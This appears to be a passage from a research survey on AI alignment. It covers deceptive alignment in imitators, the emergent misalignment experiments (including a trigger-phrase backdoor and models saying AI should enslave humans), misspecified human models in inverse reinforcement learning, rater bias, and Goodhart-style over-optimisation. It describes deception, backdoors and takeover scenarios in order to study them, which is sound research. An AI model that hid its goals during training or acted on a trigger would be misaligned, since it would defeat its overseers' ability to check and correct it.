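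If the direct program is 20 bits shorter, it has about a million times the weight of the program with the beings. That still might not make a predictor safe if it acts by sampling from all its hypotheses. If rogue hypotheses have one millionth of the weight, and a million separate runs each give them one chance to be sampled, the probability that at least one run acts on one is about 63 per cent. An imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree could catch some of these cases. This scenario is remote for the neural networks that developers train today, since they do a limited amount of computation for each token and cannot simulate a universe with a civilisation in it.

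### Good predictions from a system with another goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of deceptive alignment, in which a system with its own goal behaves as its trainers want so that training will not alter the goal, then pursues that goal after release. The paper's examples involve reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter had to adapt the argument to imitation themselves, and they object to people citing the paper as if it already covered imitators. They report that Hubinger thinks the argument applies to any training method.

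Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make its predictions of people more accurate. Two kinds of network could predict people equally well. One simulates what the person might do and reports the result. The other contains an agent that has worked out that it is running on a computer on Earth, that wrong predictions will change its parameters, and that its outputs will affect the world after release, so it predicts people accurately for as long as it needs to. Hubinger and colleagues said only that training might produce the second kind.

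Cohen and Hutter's first objection is that an agent inside an imitator has no reason to hold these beliefs. Training can favour such an agent only for making the next prediction more accurate, and it could do that without considering anything that happens after the computation ends. It may know a great deal about people and the planet without representing its own choices as affecting them. The objection is more persuasive for an abstract predictor than for a language model, whose training text includes descriptions of how developers train and release language models. Even so, a model could predict that text well without using the information to plan.

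Cohen and Hutter's other objection concerns the training algorithm. To predict people well, a deceptive network must include a part that computes what a person would do. The agent only approves that part's answer every time. The agent's parameters would be more useful for improving the prediction, so training should gradually repurpose them. The agent cannot prevent this, because its only safe choice at each step is to approve, and always making the same choice gives it no way to steer changes to a very large number of parameters.

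The argument is more complicated if the agent and the predicting part share parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare that case to a network that learns to identify the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording. If it then trains only on pictures, it gradually loses its ability to recognise artists. They expect an unused ability to scheme to fade in the same way, but they acknowledge that this depends on the network's design and "is not a knockdown argument".

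It is uncertain how fast a deceptive agent within the network would fade. Training changes parameters according to their effect on predictions, so there may be very little pressure to remove an agent that never changes a prediction. A large network with spare capacity could keep such useless machinery for a long time. This could explain how the agent survives but not how it arose, and the original argument depends on both. Of the three main arguments, this one is the most relevant to present methods because it concerns neural networks of the kind developers use. Experiments on how long unused behaviour persists could settle part of it.

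### Attention, stories and subroutines

Cohen and Hutter also answer three other, shorter arguments. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that very good prediction requires choices about what to think about next, and that a process making those choices to predict accurately would benefit from controlling humanity's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the process needs to model only how its choices affect the computation around it. A model in which they also affect the outside world is more complicated, and nothing the process has observed supports the extra part, since engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effect until it produces an output. In 2023 Yudkowsky added that a system able to simulate people working out how to reach their ends must itself be able to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter answer that computing a plan is different from carrying it out. For example,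 working out which emails would get a product manufactured does not send them. An email assistant does send its outputs, but if it imitates well, they carry out plans that a person would make. The third argument comes from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen, in which a model treats its own recent outputs as the opening of a tale about a superintelligent AI and continues the tale. Cohen and Hutter point out that human authors cannot write a plan that would take over the world, so an accurate imitation of an author could not either. A model continuing such a tale with access to a mailbox could still do as much harm as a malicious person with the same access.

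### Human motives with more than human power

An imitator could also be dangerous without a hidden agent if it faithfully copied a person but was in a position no person has ever held. Matthew Barnett raised this in 2024 in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's preprint. He agreed with its title but found its argument weak. He wrote that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, which is no evidence of what people would do if they could. He expects imitators to be safe mainly because they will not be very powerful, but he considers this an unsound basis for safety in the long run.

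Vasco Grilo replied that most people eventually lose interest in more power. Someone who receives 10 million dollars will seldom take large risks to turn it into 10 trillion. He added that people gain power gradually, so a good imitator would too, and that many other imitators would be there to hold it back. Barnett accepted that a good imitator would probably avoid very large risks. But he thought many people would take the 10 trillion dollars without broad consent if they could get and spend it, and he would be surprised if fewer than one in ten would. Both were fairly confident that the great majority of people would not want to cause human extinction.

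Barnett's objection therefore undermines mainly one half of the simple case. History is weak evidence that a copy with enormous power would not use it to dominate people, but it is better evidence that a copy of a typical person would not want everyone dead. In the same discussion, Geoffrey Miller pointed out that some people do want human extinction, or at least the death of a large share of humanity, and that an imitator might copy them. A company can choose which employee its email assistant copies, but the people a language model imitates include everyone who wrote its training text.

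Large numbers of copies create a further difficulty for Grilo's reply, because copies can hold each other back only to the extent that they differ. Suppose one person in a thousand would abuse a certain power. If a thousand different people each hold a share of it, on average one will abuse it and the other 999 can object. If a thousand copies of one randomly chosen person hold it, the average number of abusers is still one, but there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all thousand are abusers and nobody is left to object.

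Ten thousand copies of the representative, each working at 50 times her pace, would do half a million years of her work in a year, and her manager could read almost none of it. Her records contain nothing about how she would act with that much influence and so little supervision. Even if an imitator predicted her perfectly in every recorded situation, neither the engineers nor the representative herself would know what it would do in this one.

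### Whether imitation can lead to new knowledge

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts much of the case for safety but doubts that pure imitation can do what developers will want. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he argues that in practice an AI can achieve impressive things only by copying what skilled people do or by searching for actions that bring about a result, an approach he calls consequentialism. In his view, imitators are not ruthless by default because the people they copy are not, whereas systems that search for results are, because they will use any action that helps.

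Byrnes then describes two possible futures. In the first, which he expects, language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, never get far beyond what people already know, and are eventually overtaken by some other kind of AI. In the second, developers find a way to take language models far beyond human data, but only by making them choose actions for their results. He thinks that in both cases the most capable systems will not be imitators, so an argument that imitators are safe will not apply to them.

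To support this, Byrnes imagines millions of language models living in a virtual world inside a sealed box for thousands of years. People in a similar position invented writing, science and industry. To do the same, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he thinks errors would accumulate until the process went astray. If they kept whatever worked, results would increasingly shape their behaviour and the influence of the original human examples would fade.

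One commenter objected that people did invent writing, so a model that cannot invent things is simply a bad imitation of people. The commenter added that people choose ideas by their results without becoming ruthless, because they also have social instincts, and that a good imitation might inherit both traits. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an area of mathematics, but cannot imitate the learning that takes him from one to the other. A model that had read the diaries of a thousand such students would learn the mathematics and the usual misconceptions, but he doubts that it would learn how to master a different subject that nobody had written about.

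Byrnes makes the claim more precise in the discussion of another of his posts, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He imagines a language model that is trained on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it could not develop the subject beyond what the books contain. Unlike a human student, who changes as she reads, the model has fixed parameters, so it has to process the books afresh for each token it produces, with only a fixed number of computing steps in which to understand them. Eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who does not yet understand matrices. He thinks notes that the model wrote for itself would not help, because they would be as unintelligible to it as the books.

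A commenter answered that notes can remove the limit on the number of steps. Once a model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation suited to itself, absorb it quickly at the next token, and build on it. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this and might have to learn it through reinforcement learning. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Discoveries by existing models would not settle the question either, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train them.

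AI companies have been working on such learning, often called continual learning, and researchers disagree about how hard it is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saw the lack of it as a major obstacle in 2025, while Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

The effect on safety depends on what guides the learning. If the email assistant keeps any new habit that increases sales, its behaviour will increasingly depend on what sells, and having started as a copy of a decent person will be less and less reassuring. The original argument would still apply if the assistant changed only in the ways the representative would have. Byrnes thinks imitation cannot produce such a learner, and nobody has yet disproved this by building one.

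Byrnes also roughly estimates how imitative language models are now. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) gives a made-up example in which a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1 per cent after pretraining and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning. On those figures, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 doublings of that chance. The remaining eight still matter, because they turn a proof that almost never appears into one that appears nearly a third of the time. Byrnes expects the model to become less safe as reinforcement learning contributes more.

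### Experiments on flawed examples

Experiments cannot test a takeover by a superhuman imitator, but they can show how models generalise from bad demonstrations. The best-known result comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The experimenters used supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The experimenters then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

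On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave answers hostile or harmful to people, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent.

Two comparison models help to explain the change. One learned from secure code and did not become hostile, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the problem. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training examples asked for that code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and it hardly changed either. The hostile model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a trusting user dangerous code, and applied it to other subjects.

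The experimenters also trained a model on examples in which the code was insecure if the request contained a particular trigger phrase and secure otherwise. The model gave hostile answers about half the time with the phrase and almost never without it. Supervised training can therefore produce a model that passes ordinary tests but misbehaves when given a signal. This result falls short of what the deceptive alignment argument depends on, which is that the signal and the bad behaviour arise from honest records, because the experimenters put both into the training data.

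Later work found the effect in other models and with other data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it at rates of up to 40 per cent by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips on extreme sports. It also appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) traced much of the effect to internal features associated with malicious characters in the training text, and found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. In January 2026 *Nature* published an expanded version of the original study, in which models gave hostile answers in as many as half of cases.

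This means that a narrow fault in the demonstrations given to an email assistant may affect its behaviour more broadly. If a firm fine-tunes the assistant on replies that conceal product defects from clients, the assistant might also start to mislead the representative. Checking how well it copies replies about defects would not reveal this.

The experiments do not show that accurate imitation leads to takeover. The models had already gone through reinforcement learning, so they were not pure imitators, and most of the tests measured their written answers to questions. Their hostile answers also resemble things people have written, especially for fictional villains, so a defender of the simple safety case can say that the models were accurately imitating bad characters. But the defender must then accept that a small set of examples can change which character a model imitates, in ways its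 developers did not intend. That is a problem for the safety case, which relies on the model imitating a character who would not want everyone dead.

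## How a wrong account of human behaviour distorts the inferred values

A system that infers a person's values has to explain her behaviour, not just predict it as an imitator does, and the same behaviour usually has several possible explanations. The sales representative's delays with difficult clients, for example, could come from indifference or from dread.

Inverse reinforcement learning relies on the human model to choose between such explanations. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure in general terms. The human model is a function $f$ that takes a scoring function $R$ and gives the policy of a person with those values. The learner observes a policy and looks for a scoring function that would produce it. If the person really turns her values into behaviour by some other function $g$, the learner ends up with a solution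 of

$$f(R_{\text{learned}}) = g(R_{\text{true}}).$$

This equation describes a learner with unlimited data, so more observations will not remove an error caused by the difference between $f$ and $g$.

### Cake or salad

The most common human model says that people usually choose the better option and choose a worse one less often the worse it is. Researchers call it Boltzmann rationality. The probability of action $a$ is

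$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the value of the action to the person, including whatever it leads to later. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and at a very high $\beta$ she almost never makes a mistake.

Suppose the representative takes cake over salad at lunch 73 per cent of the time. Dividing the two probabilities and taking logarithms gives

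$$\beta\,\bigl(Q(\text{cake}) - Q(\text{salad})\bigr) = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.0.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the inferred gap in value is about 1.0. With $\beta = 0.5$, it is about 2.0, because a less reliable chooser must have a stronger preference to pick her preferred lunch 73 per cent of the time. We cannot tell from her lunches alone which value of $\beta$ is right. But if the same $\beta$ applies to everything she does, using the wrong value is harmless, because it multiplies every gap by the same number.

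A wrong $\beta$ stops being harmless if her reliability varies. Say she decides carefully in the morning ($\beta = 2$) and hastily in the evening ($\beta = 0.5$). In the morning she works on quotes before reports 73 per cent of the time, and in the evening she phones clients instead of emailing them 62 per cent of the time. The true gaps in value between the options are about 0.5 in the morning and 1.0 in the evening. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ throughout infers 1.0 and 0.5. It correctly infers which option she prefers in each case, but it also infers that the morning choice matters twice as much to her as the evening one, when the opposite is true.

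Ignoring habit can cause a worse error, because it can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose she picks up the cake without thinking on 60 per cent of days and follows the exponential rule with $\beta = 1$ on the others. To reach 73 per cent overall, she must take cake on only 32.5 per cent of the days when she really chooses, so the gap is about $-0.7$ and she prefers salad. A learner that makes no allowance for habit infers that she prefers cake, and observing another thousand lunches will make it more certain. With the overall rate at 73 per cent, the learner gets the sign wrong whenever habit accounts for more than 46 per cent of her lunches.

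### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner that considers habit and every other bias cannot infer a person's values from her behaviour without further assumptions. They represent her values as a scoring function, $R$, and call whatever turns those values into behaviour her planner, $p$, so that her policy is $\pi = p(R)$. Even if the learner knows $\pi$ perfectly and can predict what she would do in any situation, it cannot work out $R$, because every scoring function is compatible with her behaviour. For any $R$, there is a planner that ignores $R$ and still produces $\pi$.

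A preference for simple explanations usually rescues a learner from this kind of result. Here it makes matters worse, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- She values nothing, and her planner produces $\pi$ whatever her values are.
- She values doing exactly what she does in each situation, for its own sake, and she always does it.
- She hates exactly what she does in each situation, and she always picks what she hates most.

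Any explanation contains all the information in $\pi$, since running the planner on the values produces $\pi$. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$, and each of these three is that program plus a few lines. A sensible explanation has to specify more, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what she will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann could not prove that sensible explanations are longer, because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". They argue for it on the grounds that human biases are complex and that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

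Another part of their result does not depend on that argument. Reversing both the planner $p$ and the values $R$ in any explanation $(p, R)$ leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the person then has the opposite values and a planner that works against them. The reversal takes only a short piece of code, so a simplicity prior barely distinguishes a sales representative who wants sales and pursues them sensibly from one who wants to lose every sale and is very bad at losing them.

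In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, he has been betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want his money and believe that her hand probably wins. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that he has the better cards. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, her code might reveal her motive, provided the reader knew what its variables stood for. If she is human, an observer could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such an observer already assumes a great deal about people.

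These assumptions are called normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which values are likely. People often agree about what someone wants and where she is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Assuming that the representative is fairly competent rules out the reversed explanation, but not the idea that she values doing exactly what she does, since on that view she is perfectly competent. Ruling that out requires an assumption about values, such as that they depend on a few features of the outcome. Another approach is to observe her on tasks where her aims are known, learn her biases there, and assume she has the same biases elsewhere. Most inverse reinforcement learning fixes the planner in advance, which also avoids the result, but the inferred values are then only as good as the chosen human model.

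### Which wrong assumptions the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong three standard human models can be before they mislead the learner. The first says that people always act optimally, the second is the exponential rule, and the third, maximal causal entropy, says that people maximise their total score plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. The easier of two tests for the learned values is whether they have the same best policies as the true values, and the harder is whether they rank all policies in the same order.

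| Human model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Exponential rule | Any, if the best action is always the likeliest and no action has zero probability | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The exponential rule does much better than the assumption of optimality. It covers the changes in the representative's reliability during the day, because she is still more likely to choose the better option in each decision, but it doesn't cover her cake habit or her tendency to put off difficult clients, where she is more likely to choose the worse one.

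Even the tolerant entry in the table holds only in the environment where the learner observed her. If actions have different consequences in another environment, none of the three models guarantees that the learner will find the best policy there, even when the model is exactly correct. This weakens one of the main reasons for inferring values, which is to handle new situations.

A human model also includes a discount factor, $\gamma$, which sets how much a later benefit counts compared with the same benefit now, and an account of what each action leads to. Any error in either can make the learned values fail both tests. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a very small error would at least leave the learned values similar to the true ones, but their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found no such guarantee. It measures the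 distance between two scoring functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated scoring functions are about 0.5 apart. However small the error in $\gamma$ or in the assumed consequences, the learned values can end up about 0.5 from the true ones.

In an invented example, the representative can offer a price cut that loses her 99 points today and brings in 100 points of repeat business next month. She also gets 0.5 points of enjoyment from doing the client a favour. If she values a benefit next month at 98 per cent of the same benefit today, the offer is worth $98 - 99 + 0.5 = -0.5$ to her, and with $\beta = 1$ she makes it 38 per cent of the time. A learner that knows the loss and the repeat business, but assumes a figure of 99 per cent, calculates that the two cancel exactly. It then explains her reluctance by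 concluding that she dislikes doing favours.

The error of 0.01 matters because it multiplies a stake of 100. In general, let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each situation. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the score for every move from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ makes no difference to someone whose discount factor is $\gamma$. To someone with a different factor $\gamma'$, it has the same effect as adding

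$$(\gamma - \gamma')\,\Phi(s'),$$

and a large enough $\Phi$ makes this outweigh everything else she values.

The 2024 paper also shows that small errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred values, even if the human model is right. This applies to any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with values. Under the exponential rule, for instance, someone who picks an option 51 per cent of the time has the opposite preference from someone who picks it 49 per cent of the time, though their records look almost the same. Confusing the two hardly matters if neither cares much about the choice, but a person may also choose almost at random between options that matter a lot to her, because she is distracted or cannot tell them apart.

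These are worst-case results, so a single pair of scoring functions is enough to defeat a guarantee, even if the learner would do well on nearly all the others. Skalse and Abate note that a learner might avoid the bad cases by considering a narrower set of scoring functions that still includes the true one.

### When the error stays in proportion

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It describes a person's values by a list of numbers, $\theta$, and measures the human model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour.

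Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result for actions on a continuous scale. Given any set of recordings, they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as they like to the human model, but whose values the learner gets badly wrong. They do this by changing her behaviour only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In their example, a person wants actions near 0 but greatly overrates a tiny range of actions next to 1. If the only recorded action is 1, the learner infers that she wants action 1. Such a coincidence seems unlikely in practice, and Hong and colleagues think so too.

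Their positive result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that once an action has become less attractive as $\theta$ moves in one direction, it does not become attractive again further on. The expected squared error in the inferred values then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_{\text{learned}} - \theta_{\text{true}}\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

where $D$ is the average divergence from the person's real behaviour to the human model in the situations she gets into, and $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

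The limit can still be very loose. In the cake example, $c$ can be no larger than the smallest value of $P(\text{cake}) \times P(\text{salad})$ over all the gaps the learner considers. If she would take cake 99 per cent of the time at some of those gaps, $c$ is about 0.01 and the squared error can be up to 200 times the divergence. The assumption can also fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues give an example of a nine-square grid in which going up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

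Their experiments were more encouraging than the formula. In small grid worlds, simulated walkers could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a dangerous route to a goal worth 3. Some walkers underestimated their chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. The learner assumed they had neither fault and had to infer the value of the goal. Its error grew less than proportionately with the divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour. The same happened in a version of the game Lunar Lander, where the learner inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged the engine or were still learning to fly.

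The experimenters then recorded 10 people playing the game and trained an imitator on their combined flights. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner made its largest errors about the pad when the human model assumed near-perfect flying. Those errors shrank as the experimenters made the model more like the imitator, and small mistakes in the model never produced a terrible estimate.

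The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In these experiments the learner knew everything about the task except one number, so huge sums that cancel could not arise. Skalse and Abate let the true values be almost any scoring function. They also object that two scoring functions can be a tiny distance apart as lists of numbers and still rank every policy in opposite orders. That is a fair criticism of the general theorem, but it hardly applies when the only unknown is the position of a landing pad. An assistant's situation is closer to the experiments if it has to infer only how the representative trades speed against thoroughness, and closer to the theorems if it has to infer everything she cares about.

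### Learning the biases from data

If a fixed human model is the weak point, a learner could try to infer the person's biases as well. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who underestimates the work a paper needs. The student expects it to take two weeks, allows a month, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. A learner that instead blames a weakness for short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. An assistant trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

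Shah and colleagues replaced the fixed planner with a neural network that takes a map and a scoring function and produces a policy. They tested two ways to get around the impossibility result, both of which assume that the person plans the same way on similar tasks. In the first, they trained the network on tasks where the person's values were known, then used it to infer her values on the rest. In the second, they learned the planner and the values together, starting from the assumption that she was close to optimal. The demonstrators were simulated and had faults such as overconfidence, short-sightedness and a tendency to give in to nearby temptations.

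Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this reduced performance much more than learning the planner improved it. A simple human model that was slightly wrong therefore did better overall. This result reflects the limits of the networks available in 2019 as much as those of the idea, so better networks might change it. The method would still need the extra assumptions, and Shah and colleagues concede that real people probably have different biases on different tasks.

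*Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew a simulated person's bias with learners that always used the exponential rule. Using the wrong model harmed the inference of values far more than the biases themselves did, and some biases even made values easier to infer. In one case, a short-sighted walker goes to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A learner that knows she is short-sighted draws no conclusion about the distant reward, while one that uses the exponential rule concludes that it can't be much larger than the nearby one.

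### Raters who err in the same direction

Developers of language models usually infer values from judgements. A rater sees two responses and picks the better one, and the developers fit a reward model $r$ so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the exponential rule with two options and $\beta = 1$, so the arithmetic from the cake and salad example also applies here.

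Careless raters do limited harm. Suppose careful raters would prefer one response 73 per cent of the time, but the actual raters choose at random in one comparison in five. The preference falls to 68 per cent, and the fitted gap between the two responses' scores falls from 1.0 to about 0.8. The better response still scores higher, and developers can become as sure of that ranking as they like by collecting more ratings.

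A bias that raters share does not average out. If two responses are equally good but tired raters pick the more reassuring one 60 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score that response 0.4 higher. Ten times as many ratings from equally tired people would only make the estimate of that gap more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about any condition that raters share and that shifts their judgements on a particular kind of prompt. The reward model can also learn to associate the wording they favoured with quality and score it higher on other prompts.

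Some errors arise even where most people's judgement is sound. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used responses that isolated particular superficial features to test models trained on human preferences. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of evaluations. The paper traces the problem to the training data, in which such features are easy for a reward model to rely on. The tests were designed to expose these biases, so the rate does not show how often the models are wrong on ordinary responses.

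One remedy is to model what people believe when they act or judge. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) cites a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that infers both a person's values and her mistaken beliefs about how the environment works. This method might infer that the representative ignored a client because she thought he was on holiday. But any such method must still assume something about how she acts on her beliefs, because this can't be inferred from her behaviour alone.

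Errors that treat all options alike, such as a wrong $\beta$ that applies everywhere or slips that are equally likely in either direction, are benign because they make the inferred preferences too strong or too weak without reversing them. If the person chooses more reliably in some decisions than in others, the learner can still work out which option she prefers, but it can't safely weigh one preference against another. A slightly wrong discount factor or belief about consequences does little harm when the learner has only a few numbers to infer and knows the rest, but it can do a great deal when the learner has to infer everything. The most worrying errors are habits, false beliefs and shared biases that favour the same option every time, because they can reverse an inferred preference, and extra data will only make the learner more confident in the result.

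## When optimisation turns a small error in learned values into large harm

Even a well-designed learner will end up with values that are somewhat wrong, and the harm depends on how the system uses them. An assistant that used its learned score only to sort the representative's inbox would put a few messages in the wrong order. If it searches thousands of possible replies for the one with the highest score, it may well pick the one whose score is most inflated. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a reinforcement learner from 2016 that scored highly in a racing video game without completing the course. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

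### The dispute over fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He imagined a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom. It might find one excellent experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of having helped a friend without caring whether it had helped anyone. Yudkowsky thought that more than one such omission, though not every one, would do this much harm. He left most of the supporting argument to his earlier essays.

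Katja Grace (2022) disagrees in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is short for existential risk). She argues that these examples remove a whole component of value, so they are weak evidence about what happens when every component is present but slightly off. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but software that learns from photographs does not leave out noses. Grace looked at a website that generates pictures of imaginary people and found almost no deformed faces, though she had once seen a grossly deformed one. A person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but Grace thinks a system that learns from plenty of data is unlikely to make that kind of mistake.

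Grace adds that people's values differ, so leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within the human range might be no worse than leaving it to some other person. The dispute is then about whether the AI's error would be larger than people could tolerate. Nobody knows how large an error people could tolerate, but Grace thinks the AI's error could be very small, unless training produces a system that hides its own goals, as in deceptive alignment.

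Critics of the face analogy object that a generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser searches for whatever scores highest. The equivalent test would be to train a classifier to recognise faces, then search all possible images for the one it scores highest. That image generally doesn't look like a face, because the classifier was trained on ordinary pictures and the search goes far beyond them. Learned values resemble the classifier more than the generator, which is closer to an imitator, so the generator's success is weak evidence about learned values.

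Defenders of the analogy reply that good image generators combine any classifier score with a model of what real images look like, rather than maximising the score alone. They say an AI could plan similarly, by choosing among realistic plans. Critics answer that this works by keeping to what is typical, and a plan for something nobody has ever done isn't typical. Both points seem right insofar as the generated faces support imitation and mild selection but provide little reassurance about unrestricted search.

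Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "small error". If the learned score is within $\epsilon$ of the true value for every possible action, the highest-scoring action is at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best one, because the score can overrate the chosen action by at most $\epsilon$ and underrate the best one by at most $\epsilon$. In one of Grace's examples, an AI cares slightly too much about satisfaction and slightly too little about joy, which may be this kind of error. But a score can be almost perfect in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few. Suppose the assistant learns that the representative is pleased when her list of open complaints is short. If it scores actions by how short they make the list, the score works well until the assistant discovers that it can close complaints without answering them.

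### Low average error and a bad choice

Developers usually check a learned score by measuring its average error on a sample of data. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ in that data, $V(a)$ its true value and $U(a)$ its learned score. The average error is

$$\epsilon = \sum_a p(a)\,|U(a) - V(a)|.$$

Let $a^*$ be the best action and $\hat a$ the one with the highest score. Since $U(\hat a)$ is at least $U(a^*)$, the loss from choosing $\hat a$ is at most the sum of the errors on these two actions. If each has a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ in the data, then

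$$V(a^*) - V(\hat a) \le \frac{\epsilon}{p_{\min}}.$$

Suppose the learned score is wrong by an average of 0.001 points across the recorded replies. If the highest-scoring reply and the best reply each make up at least 1 per cent of those replies, choosing the highest-scoring one loses at most 0.1 points. If the chosen reply has a probability of one in a million, the limit is 1,000 points. The loss can reach that limit when the score is exact for every other reply and overrates this one by 1,000 points. A test on 10,000 replies from the same source would have about a 1 per cent chance of including the overrated reply.

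A low average error guarantees a good choice only if the data cover the actions the optimiser might choose. A policy cloned from human behaviour reaches unfamiliar situations by accident, whereas an optimiser selects for high scores and therefore favours any unfamiliar action that the score overrates.

Collecting more of the same data lowers the limit only slowly. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 points when $p_{\min}$ is one in a million, the average error would have to be one ten-millionth of a point. Often a more efficient method is to let the optimiser propose actions, ask people to judge them, and retrain the score, much as DAgger collects labels in situations the imitator has reached. But the optimiser may then find a different overrated action, and the judges have to be able to recognise a bad reply. The method would not help with the closed complaints if the representative judged the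 assistant by the list.

### Features missing from the score

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a theorem about omitted values. In their model, a person wants more of each of several features of the world, but limited resources eventually force trade-offs between them. The AI's score includes only some of these features, and the AI keeps changing the world to raise that score as far as it can.

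Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The score counts only revenue and engagement, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. The following figures assume that diversity and well-being start high and that no feature can fall below zero.

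| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best for the designers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, but the true value rises and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in their version, whichever two features they included in the score.

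The floor at zero limits the damage here. Their main theorem concerns worlds in which an omitted feature can fall much further, and it assumes that any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Under these conditions, fully optimising an incomplete score eventually pushes the world's true value below any given level, provided the omitted feature can fall far enough. This holds whichever features the designers include and however the AI searches.

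Diminishing returns are enough to produce the second condition when the features contribute to value, and use up resources, independently of one another. Let $s$ be the speed of the assistant's replies and $c$ the care it takes over them, both measured from their ideal levels. Its time is limited, so $s + c \le 0$. Let the true value be

$$V = 2 - e^{-s} - e^{-c}.$$

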